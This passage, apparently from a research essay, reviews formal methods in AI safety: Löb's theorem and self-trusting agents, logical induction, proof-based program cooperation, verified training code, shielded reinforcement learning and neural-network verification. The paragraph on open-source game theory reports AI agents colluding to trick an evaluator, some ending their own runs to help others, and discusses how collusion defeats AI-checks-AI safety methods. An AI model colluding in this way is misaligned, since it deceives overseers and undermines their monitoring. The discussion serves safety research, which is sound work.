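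The advisers also suggested working around the problem by giving an agent enough reflection axioms to trust any finite number of generations, or by building it from modules so that it could improve some while the others stayed fixed. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it didn't help. He said a large finite number of generations would help "in a sense", but MIRI wasn't planning to run an arithmetical agent and was treating the obstacle as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning.

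That answer makes the HOL work hard to defend as safety engineering, since an engineer would gladly accept a million generations of trust. It is easier to defend as basic research, but its value then depends on whether the gap matters for the AI that people build. Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align an AI that nobody understood in a principled way, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The advisers look right so far on the second question. Deep learning arrived first, and developers decide whether to use a new model mainly by testing it. Testing does not remove Yudkowsky's concern about small risks that add up over many self-modifications, but the Löbian obstacle has not been the barrier in practice.

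### Logical induction: trust without proof

MIRI's own search for a probabilistic alternative led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016. It is a theory of logical uncertainty, the subject of most of the work that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it requires every provable statement to have probability 1 from the start. Soares gives the example of a distant digit of π, which is already fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it should consider a 5 as likely as a 3.

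MIRI had two earlier methods, each of which solved half the problem. One kept probabilities consistent with logical relations, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The other learned statistical patterns, such as the frequencies of digits. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, and the new theory came from trying to combine them.

A logical inductor treats every sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. On day n it sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is its probability for φ. Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more theorems. Levine summarises the defining condition as follows: no polynomial-time trader (roughly, one whose strategy doesn't take too long to compute) with bounded risk can make unbounded profit from these prices. If the inductor kept pricing the claim "this digit is a 5" at 30 cents for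 one distant digit after another, a trader could make unbounded profit by selling the claim each time, because only about one digit in ten is a 5. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that simulates more and more traders and chooses prices that none of them can exploit for ever.

The same condition handles sentences that refer to the inductor itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is clearly above 50 cents, the sentence is false and traders profit by selling it. If the price is clearly below, the sentence is true and they profit by buying. The price therefore settles very close to 50 cents, and no contradiction follows.

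The self-trust theorem comes closest to what MIRI wanted from the tiling agents. Suppose the inductor doesn't yet know what price it will give φ on some later day m. In simplified form, the theorem states that

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

If a logical inductor learns only that it will later assign φ a probability above 90%, it should already assign φ a probability of about 90% or more. This weakens the principle "if T proves φ, then φ" by replacing proof with high confidence and certainty with approximate agreement. A logical inductor can trust its future beliefs in this way despite Löb's theorem.

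The theorem has two serious limitations. First, it holds only in the long run, and the inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Second, it concerns beliefs, whereas the original question was about actions. An agent might trust its successor's arithmetic completely and still expect it to make bad decisions. MIRI also did not offer logical induction as a practical algorithm. Reviewers had objected that even one of its precursors searches through proofs and takes exponential time. Soares replied that previous theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer, so an extremely slow algorithm was progress.

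### Self-trust since 2025

Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, and two co-authors have since returned to the question of actions, replacing proof with expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. An agent's properties tile if earlier versions trust later ones in this sense.

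Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent refuses after seeing heads, because paying can then only lose money, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent would pay after heads anyway, so it has no such reason.

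If π* is the agent's policy, u its utility and o what it observes, then the rule for choosing an action is

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a),

where the expected value E uses the agent's original beliefs and not its updated ones. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The theorem doesn't require the agent to predict its later actions, only to know that it will choose them by this rule. That is an advance on the 2013 paper, which had only a crude extension to probabilities.

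The assumptions are strong. An agent must not be punished for the way it thinks, and each self-modification may change only the response to one observation. The agent's choices in different situations must also fit together. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call their results mathematical sketches and accept that this last assumption nearly defeats the purpose of reasoning about a smarter successor.

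An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken it. Suppose the agent underestimates the value of its best future action by up to ε. The note derives that a self-modification can then look better than the best alternative by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow during the argument. If the agent learns from repeated experience, the average error shrinks towards zero. The result still requires either that the agent's choices in different situations are independent or that the agent explores its options. Exploration is a safety concern because some self-modifications can't be undone. Demski and colleagues had already observed that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, since it never sees all the consequences.

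The obstacle also appears in work on self-improving language models. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a reason not to seek a complete proof that a successor is sound, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives related limits from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate. It builds on results like Rice's theorem, which establishes that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. Such limits apply to a checker that has to judge every proposed modification. An AI could avoid them by accepting only modifications that it can check, though it would also reject some good ones. Löb's theorem is harder to avoid, because it blocks approval of a successor that follows the same rule.

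### Löb's theorem as a way to cooperate

Löb's theorem had a more encouraging application in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra space in the other program's code would prevent cooperation.

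Six researchers, including Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Herreshoff, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each first needs a proof about the other. To see why, let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. The theory can prove this implication, □φ → φ, from the source code. By Löb's theorem it also proves φ, so both programs cooperate. If the theory proves only true facts about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

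The implication □φ → φ could not be obtained in general for the reactor's successor. Here it holds for one particular φ because the programmers wrote code that makes φ true whenever a proof of φ exists.

FairBot has no time limit on its search for a proof, so it may run forever. In 2016 Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and applied it to programs that consider only proofs of at most k characters. Two such programs cooperate if k is large enough. Soares listed this among MIRI's most interesting results and described Löb's theorem as a strange tool for game theorists to use.

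Ten years later, work on this topic has moved to a university laboratory. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised these games in Lean 4, a modern proof assistant, with limits on proof length. They also settled an open problem about what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Some of their other theorems remain conditional on unanswered questions about how long certain proofs must be.

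MIRI had presented this kind of cooperation as good news, but Duclaux and colleagues are more worried about it, because many safety methods use one AI to check or argue against another, and those methods fail if the two collude. They cite reports from 2026 in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other's code, so developers might reduce collusion by restricting what AI systems can learn about one another. The experiments used small programs playing a simple game. They justify testing the idea on real AI agents, but don't yet show that it works there.

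It is also unclear how long a proof real programs would have to search for. Levine lists an open problem for mathematicians, which is to find the length of the shortest proof of φ, given a proof of □φ → φ that is k symbols long. If that length grows slowly with k, it could be computationally feasible for programs to cooperate in this way. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

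## Was verified software ever built for systems that learn?

Two university groups built verified software for systems that learn, both with money from the Future of Life Institute. At Stanford, Daniel Selsam, a participant in MIRI's 2016 workshop on formal verification, wrote a program that trains neural networks, along with a proof that the program calculates correctly. At Carnegie Mellon, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer put proved limits on a controller that learns to drive. Both systems ran, whereas MIRI's self-replacing agents never got past the planning stage.

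### A training program with a proof

Machine learning code is hard to debug because it often still learns when it contains a mistake, only less well, and its developers may blame noisy data or a poor choice of model. The main argument for formal proof in *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a 2015 grant at Stanford, is that AI software will probably seem to "degrade gracefully" despite many errors, so testing will hardly ever expose them.

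*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) gives an example from Theano, a machine-learning library that was then almost ten years old. Someone had reported a model whose training always went wrong partway through. After some experiments, the developers agreed that Theano probably had a bug, but they had not found it.

Selsam and colleagues' system, Certigrad, works on stochastic computation graphs. A computation graph is a loop-free diagram of a calculation, in which each node performs an operation and passes its result on. In a stochastic graph, some nodes draw random numbers. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the sum of the final nodes' values, averaged over all random draws.

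For example, a graph might have one adjustable parameter, θ. One node draws a number z from a bell curve centred on θ with a variance of 1, and the final node outputs z². The average output is θ² + 1, so its gradient, the rate at which it changes with θ, is 2θ. At θ = 3 the gradient is 6.

In a large model nobody can work out the average exactly, so the program estimates the gradient from random draws. It can write each draw z as θ + ε, where ε is noise centred on zero. Differentiating the cost of that draw gives 2(θ + ε). With θ at 3, the estimate is 7 if ε is 0.5 and 4 if ε is −1. Single estimates are usually wrong, but statisticians call them unbiased because they average to the true gradient, 6.

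Selsam and colleagues proved in Lean that Certigrad's estimates are unbiased:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the graph, X is the set of values at its nodes in one random run, bprop is the program's estimate, and ∇θ is the true gradient. The theorem covers every graph built from Certigrad's operations, as long as the graph is well formed and the gradients and integrals in the calculation exist and behave normally. The team also wrote a program that proves these conditions for particular models, and used it on the model they trained.

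The proof also helped them write the code. In their teaching example, a programmer needs the gradient of log(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean simplifies the claim until it has to prove that

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false for every x except 0, and the right-hand side is the correct answer. The team started Certigrad from a placeholder that always returned zero and filled it in, using the unfinished proof to work out what each branch had to compute. When they later wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results, they made two mistakes in a short piece of code, and the proof revealed both.

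Certigrad's developers tested it by training a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, on a standard collection of handwritten digits. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, but each pass through the data took 7% longer in Certigrad. Both programs ran on two processor cores, so the comparison is weak evidence about large-scale training. It does show that a proof need not slow a program down, because the computer checks the proof only once, during development.

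Certigrad kept its speed partly by leaving the heaviest arithmetic unproved. Its trusted base includes:

- **The matrix code.** An ordinary library called Eigen multiplies the matrices, and some C++ code connects it to Lean.
- **The arithmetic.** The theorem is about real numbers with unlimited precision, but the computer rounds.
- **The mathematics.** The team assumed standard facts about integrals and gradients instead of proving them.

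The last item is risky because a single false assumption can let Lean accept a proof of anything. For example, if someone assumes that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0, Lean will accept a proof that 0 = 1. Selsam and colleagues deliberately left out some conditions of this kind in their first draft. When they added them, the theorem needed two more preconditions, but the code did not change.

### What a correct gradient leaves open

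Certigrad's theorem holds for any loss that meets its conditions, so it doesn't show whether the loss is a good one. Suppose an engineer trains a car's vision system on photographs in which someone has labelled the pedestrians as road. The theorem will still hold, and the verified code will calculate the right gradients for those labels, but training will produce a network that classifies pedestrians as road.

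The theorem also covers only a single training step. It doesn't establish that a long series of steps will reach a good model, or that a model that does well on its training data will do well on other data. In the terms Russell and colleagues used, Certigrad provides verification without validity. Its builders know that they built the trainer correctly, but they still have to find out how the trained model behaves. Proving something about the finished network requires a new proof that starts from its weights.

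Verified training code therefore contributes modestly to safety. It removes one real source of failure, but most worries about advanced AI concern systems whose training code works as intended.

Funders seem to have regarded verified machine-learning software as one topic among many. Open Philanthropy gave Percy Liang, one of Certigrad's three authors, a planning grant in March 2017 and then recommended a larger one. It listed several topics Liang might pursue, including verifying the implementation of machine-learning systems and making them robust to deliberate attacks.

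### Verified learning code in 2025 and 2026

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes Certigrad's closest successor, a system that lets a programmer define a neural network inside Lean in much the same style as PyTorch, today's most popular framework. It addresses a problem that hardly came up in Certigrad. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format and verify the exported copy. If the copy differs from the original in some detail, such as how it pads the edges of an image, the proof applies to a network that nobody runs. TorchLean uses one definition for training, running and analysing the network.

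Its central theorem is that backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, gives the correct derivative of a whole graph if each basic operation in the graph has a correct derivative rule. The system also contains a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit computer arithmetic, with proofs about how it rounds, which partly closes the gap that Certigrad left. That a particular chip matches this model is a separate assumption. George and colleagues ran examples including a small GPT-style language model and image generation.

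The proof still doesn't cover the fast code for graphics processors, which does most of the computation in training large models. George and colleagues acknowledge this and publish a table of what a user has to trust in each mode. Using only the proved arithmetic is extremely slow. For one stage of refining a neural controller, ordinary Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. Certigrad's 7% figure is consistent with this, since Certigrad handed its arithmetic to Eigen.

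Other recent projects are smaller. *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster, 2025) proves the total correctness of four algorithms, meaning that each one finishes and gives the right result. Two come from machine learning: gradient descent and the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. Even these required extending Isabelle's version of Taylor's theorem.

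*Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) describes a tool that returns a derivative with a proof and the range of inputs for which the proof holds. Given log(3/x), it returns −1/x and the condition that x is not 0. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. The rules of calculus that Certigrad had to assume are now proved theorems in Lean's mathematical library, and the tool looks them up there. But it only accepts functions of one variable, and a large network has billions of variables.

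Verified software for systems that learn is still a research subject, though the tools are much better than in 2017. None of these projects verifies the software that AI companies use to train their leading models.

### Proving that a car can stop

Platzer's group instead proved properties of the actions a learner may take, without verifying the learner itself. They study cyber-physical systems such as cars and aircraft, which were also the subject of Platzer's 2015 grant.

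Platzer's differential dynamic logic describes such a machine as a small program that mixes software decisions with the equations of motion. If α is a program of this kind, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state α can reach. Here is a specification for a very simple car:

v ≥ 0 and A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p′ = v, v′ = a})*] v ≥ 0

The car either accelerates at rate A or coasts (the symbol ∪ means "or"). Its position p and speed v then change according to the differential equations in braces, for any length of time. The star means that this sequence may happen any number of times. The formula means that a car that isn't rolling backwards at the start never will be, and a proof of it covers infinitely many possible journeys.

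KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for this logic. The Future of Life Institute grant to Platzer helped pay for the first public release of the prover's source code and for a library of proof methods. The group tried out the methods on parts of its earlier proof about the aircraft system ACAS X. Platzer also required undergraduates in a course to use the prover, and the group improved it after watching them struggle.

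A more useful specification is that a car never hits an obstacle. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every 0.5 seconds. When can the car safely accelerate?

Once it has chosen to accelerate, it can't change its mind for half a second. The worst case is therefore half a second of acceleration followed by full braking:

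1. While accelerating, the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m.
2. Its speed is then 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s.
3. To stop from that speed it needs 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 m.

The total is 54.35 m. If the obstacle is at least that far away, the car may accelerate, because it will still be able to stop afterwards. If the obstacle is any closer, the controller must rule out accelerating. For a speed v, acceleration A, braking rate B and decision interval T, the condition on the distance d is

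d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B)

The proof shows that the car always keeps enough room to stop, whichever permitted action it takes. This holds no matter how the action is chosen, so a neural network or a coin toss could make the choice.

### Learning inside the limits

Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) used this freedom to make learning safe. Reinforcement learning is dangerous in a real car because the controller has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Fulton and Platzer let the learner experiment only with actions that the proof allows.

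Their method depends on two checks that run while the machine is operating. A tool called ModelPlex derives both from the specification and proves them correct. The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits an action. The model monitor compares what just happened with what the equations predicted. As long as the predictions hold, the learner may choose only permitted actions. If they fail, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try any action.

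Fulton and Platzer proved that a learner restricted in this way never reaches an unsafe state if the model of the environment is accurate. The braking car example shows how important that condition is.

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes provide only 3 m/s². The car is 54.35 m from the obstacle, so the controller lets it accelerate. Half a second later it is doing 21 m/s with 44.1 m left, but it now needs 73.5 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. The model monitor detects the problem after half a second of braking, when the car has lost 1.5 m/s instead of the expected 2.5, but by then it is too late to stop.

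A faulty sensor can be worse. If the sensor always places the obstacle 5 m too far away, a car that reads 54.35 m is really 49.35 m away. It accelerates, brakes perfectly and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The model monitor never raises an alarm, because the measured distance shrinks exactly as the equations predict. *Research Projects of André Platzer* describes a project that aims to address this weakness by reasoning separately about what is true and what the machine believes.

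Engineers can build in a margin by assuming that the brakes might deliver no more than 3 m/s². The car may then accelerate only when the obstacle is at least 83.75 m away. This keeps it safe on that wet road, but the same limit applies on a dry one, where a shorter distance would be enough.

Fulton and Platzer tested their method in a simulation in which one car follows another. The proved condition has the same form as the braking sum, with the distance and speed measured relative to the car in front. The learner used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how good each action has been in each situation. After training, they ran the resulting controller from 12,848 starting states. These were the results after 100,000 steps of training:

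| Simulation | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | With proved limits | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Without limits | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random disturbances | With proved limits | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random disturbances | Without limits | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

When the model was accurate, the limits prevented every crash, as the theorem guaranteed. But the car fell too far behind the one in front about 96% of the time. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to fewer cases of falling behind, yet their figures show more than five times as many as without the limits. The limits mostly replaced crashes with failures to keep up. They also produced more good drives, though still under 4%, and the unrestricted learner performed so poorly that it is a weak baseline.

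In the disturbed simulation, the cars suddenly moved two units closer together in 5% of steps. A few crashes came back because no theorem covered those jumps. Fulton and Platzer then tried rewarding the learner for returning to situations the model describes. With disturbances in half of all steps, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

Their follow-up paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), called good behaviour under a single accurate model "ultimately insufficient" for complex environments and introduced ways to update a model without losing the proof.

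### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues reached a similar design from a different branch of formal methods in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). The engineer supplies a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, and an algorithm automatically generates the protective component, a shield that blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation.

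Their running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The engineer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X) to ordinary logic. For example, the formula

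G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

means that whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move for the controller that the model allows. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system within those states.

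Nobody had to work out the resulting shield's limits by hand. It won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve could let in 6 litres before it is allowed to close again, enough to fill the tank from 94 litres. Near the bottom, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve is allowed to reopen.

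A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield can also be placed after the learner, where it lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, so it also works with a finished controller that nobody can retrain. With this second arrangement, the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because it is never exposed to their consequences, and the shield has to stay on permanently.

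Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in several simulations. In one, a car controlled by a small neural network learned to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. Robots in two grid worlds also learned faster with a shield. Each shield took at most about two seconds to compute.

The hardest test was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged. The learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen level from the game's memory. A real vehicle has no such source of perfect information. Software must turn camera images into distances and speeds before a shield can use them, and in modern systems that software is usually another neural network.

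### Who uses these methods now

Both lines of work moved into robotics, control engineering and vehicle software. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA helped fund the shielding paper. DARPA also set up the Assured Autonomy programme to seek continuing evidence that vehicles and other machines with learned components were safe.

Researchers are still publishing on the same tools. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies Platzer's prover to cars with neural controllers. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) combines proof and shielding. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns the problem with the car that fell behind, which is how to keep an agent safe without stopping it from getting anything done. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification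 in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) continues the work in general-purpose proof assistants.

Research on verified limits was therefore absorbed into neighbouring fields, where it is doing reasonably well, but it has had much less influence on the AI systems that worry safety researchers most. This is partly because perception is hard to verify. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) contrasts proofs about an explicit model with learned controllers that map sensor readings directly to actions, without ever producing a distance that could be used in a proof.

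The larger obstacle is the need for a model of the world. A few numbers and two equations are enough to model a braking car. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main drawback of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the situation.

A developer can easily stop an AI agent that handles someone's email and files from deleting anything outside a given folder, because a checker only has to inspect the command. A spending limit is also easy to enforce, since it needs only a running total. These rules are useful, and they resemble the isolation that protected the HACMS helicopter. But whether a message breaks a rule such as "never send a message that misleads the reader" depends on what the reader already believes and how the message would change that. A shield for that rule would need a model of the reader as dependable as the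 equations for a braking car, and nobody knows how to write such a model.

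## Can a trained neural network be verified?

The shields that protect a self-driving car rely on distances and speeds that often come from a neural network. A proof about the training code doesn't cover that network either. Some specialists in formal methods therefore tried to verify trained networks directly, by proving limits on their output. This now works for small networks and a few fairly large ones, but only if someone can write the limits as a precise statement about numbers.

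### The specification of a pedestrian

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explained why verifying a system that learns would be hard. A verifier normally needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check. It then checks whether the system satisfies the property, and usually produces a counterexample if it does not. Learning complicates all three inputs. The system may be a network with thousands of parameters that keeps changing as it learns. The environment may be rush-hour traffic, where engineers might not be able to list the relevant variables. The property may be hard to specify, and Seshia and colleagues asked what the specification could be for software that distinguishes humans from other objects on the road.

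Two short clauses fully specify a program that finds the larger of two numbers. To specify a pedestrian detector as fully, an engineer would need a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly those pictures that contain a pedestrian, including pictures of people in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a van. Anyone who had that formula could use it instead of the network.

Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object. This specification is much easier to write and doesn't mention machine learning. But, as they acknowledged, the car can only check the distance with its own sensors. If the vision software misses a child, the car may register that the road is clear and the specification is met. The whole-car property defines failure, but proving that the car satisfies it still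 requires an assumption about what the network recognises.

Much of the later research settled for a property called local robustness. Take a picture x that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and a small number δ. The network is robust at x if

for every picture x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

The property matters because tiny changes, often invisible to people, can make a network misclassify a picture. Specifying it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, only that pictures nearly identical to a labeled one receive the same label. For the same reason, it gives no assurance about a new photograph of a different person.

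### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Most of the early work concerned networks built from ReLUs, units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged (it is "active") and turns a negative one into zero ("inactive"). For any given set of active ReLUs, the rest of the network is linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

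Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no method is likely to be fast on every network. They showed that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies a list of clauses such as "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". One ReLU is enough to compute a clause:

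y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If at least one q is 1, y is 1, and otherwise y is 0. The network adds up the results of all n clauses, so a verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n has solved the puzzle.

Reluplex was designed to exploit the possibility that worst cases are rare in practice. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its values before and after, and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It solves the linear equations, finds a ReLU whose two values don't match, repairs it, and then fixes any constraints the repair broke. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive one only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived were often enough to determine which of the others were active.

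Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its heading, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right".

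On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three and Reluplex answered all eight. Harder properties took much longer:

- **An intruder directly ahead.** In one such situation, the networks must never advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for 42 networks, at an average of 11 minutes each.
- **A distant, slower intruder.** The score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours each, and ran out of time on the other four.
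- **A nearby intruder approaching from the left.** The network must advise "strong right". The proof for one network took more than five hours.
- **A large vertical separation after "weak left" advice.** The network must repeat that advice or report no conflict. After 11 hours Reluplex found an input that breaks the rule, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

These are real specifications, because an aviation engineer can state the correct advice in terms of distances and angles. But a proof that a network advises "strong right" does not establish that the aircraft will miss each other. Katz and colleagues hoped to combine their method with the earlier analysis of ACAS X by Platzer and others, which did model the aircraft's motion. They also conceded that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its answers were not strictly guaranteed to be correct. Other researchers still build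 on the algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

### Bounds instead of cases

A cheaper approach is to calculate how far each value in the network can vary. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = h₂ − h₁

Interval arithmetic works forwards from the ranges of the inputs:

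1. x₁ − x₂ is between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. It is always positive, so h₁ has the same range.
2. x₁ + x₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and so is h₂.
3. y is therefore between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Both ReLUs are always active here, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval [0.6, 1.4] is sound, meaning that it contains every possible output, but it is twice as wide as the true range. For y to reach 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 when the network computes h₂ and 1.1 when it computes h₁. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't track that both calculations use the same x₁. It can prove that y is above 0.5 but not that y is above 0.7, although both are true.

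The error grows with depth. Suppose the network also computes h₁ + h₂ and passes it, along with y, to a second block of the same design. The true range of the second block's y is [1.6, 2.4], but interval arithmetic gives [0.4, 3.6], which is four times as wide. After a third block, the true range is [3.2, 4.8] but interval arithmetic gives [−2.4, 9.2], so the method no longer proves that the output is positive.

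Better tools keep a formula for each value instead of two numbers. In this example they would carry x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ forward, subtract the first from the second and get exactly 2x₂. When a ReLU might be active or inactive, they enclose it between straight lines. If z lies between −1 and 1, for instance, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. If the final bound is still too loose, the tools split the problem into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 and calculate new bounds for each part. Reluplex splits cases in the same way, but these tools can use graphics processors to bound a great many cases at once.

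### Training networks that are easier to verify

Interval arithmetic is too crude for most ordinary networks, but it takes little enough computation to use at every step of training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). For each training picture, their program calculates the lowest score the correct label could get if the pixels changed slightly, and the highest score each wrong label could get. Training then adjusts the network's weights to push the first score above the others. This approach, now known as certified training, produces networks for which even crude bounds are good enough.

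These networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. If each colour value may change by 2 levels out of 255, one network classifies 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and the verifier can prove robustness for 66.0% of them. If the change may be 8 levels, the figures for another network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% correctly, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to accept many more mistakes in ordinary use.

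Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it never looks inside them. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this label wins with probability at least p, which must be above one half, then no change smaller than

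R = σ × z(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. If σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, R is about 0.32. R measures the total change to the picture, as a straight-line distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph, 0.32 is about a fifth of one brightness level in each value. The program can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies to the noisy vote, not to the original network.

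DeepMind brought several of these methods together in a 2019 statement, *Towards Robust and Verified AI*, which proposed searching systematically for violations of a specification, training networks to satisfy it, and proving that they do. DeepMind acknowledged that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely, and expected that more capable systems would have to learn part of their specification from human feedback. It therefore treated verification as one part of safety research, a more modest role than Omohundro had given it.

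### What verifiers could do in 2026

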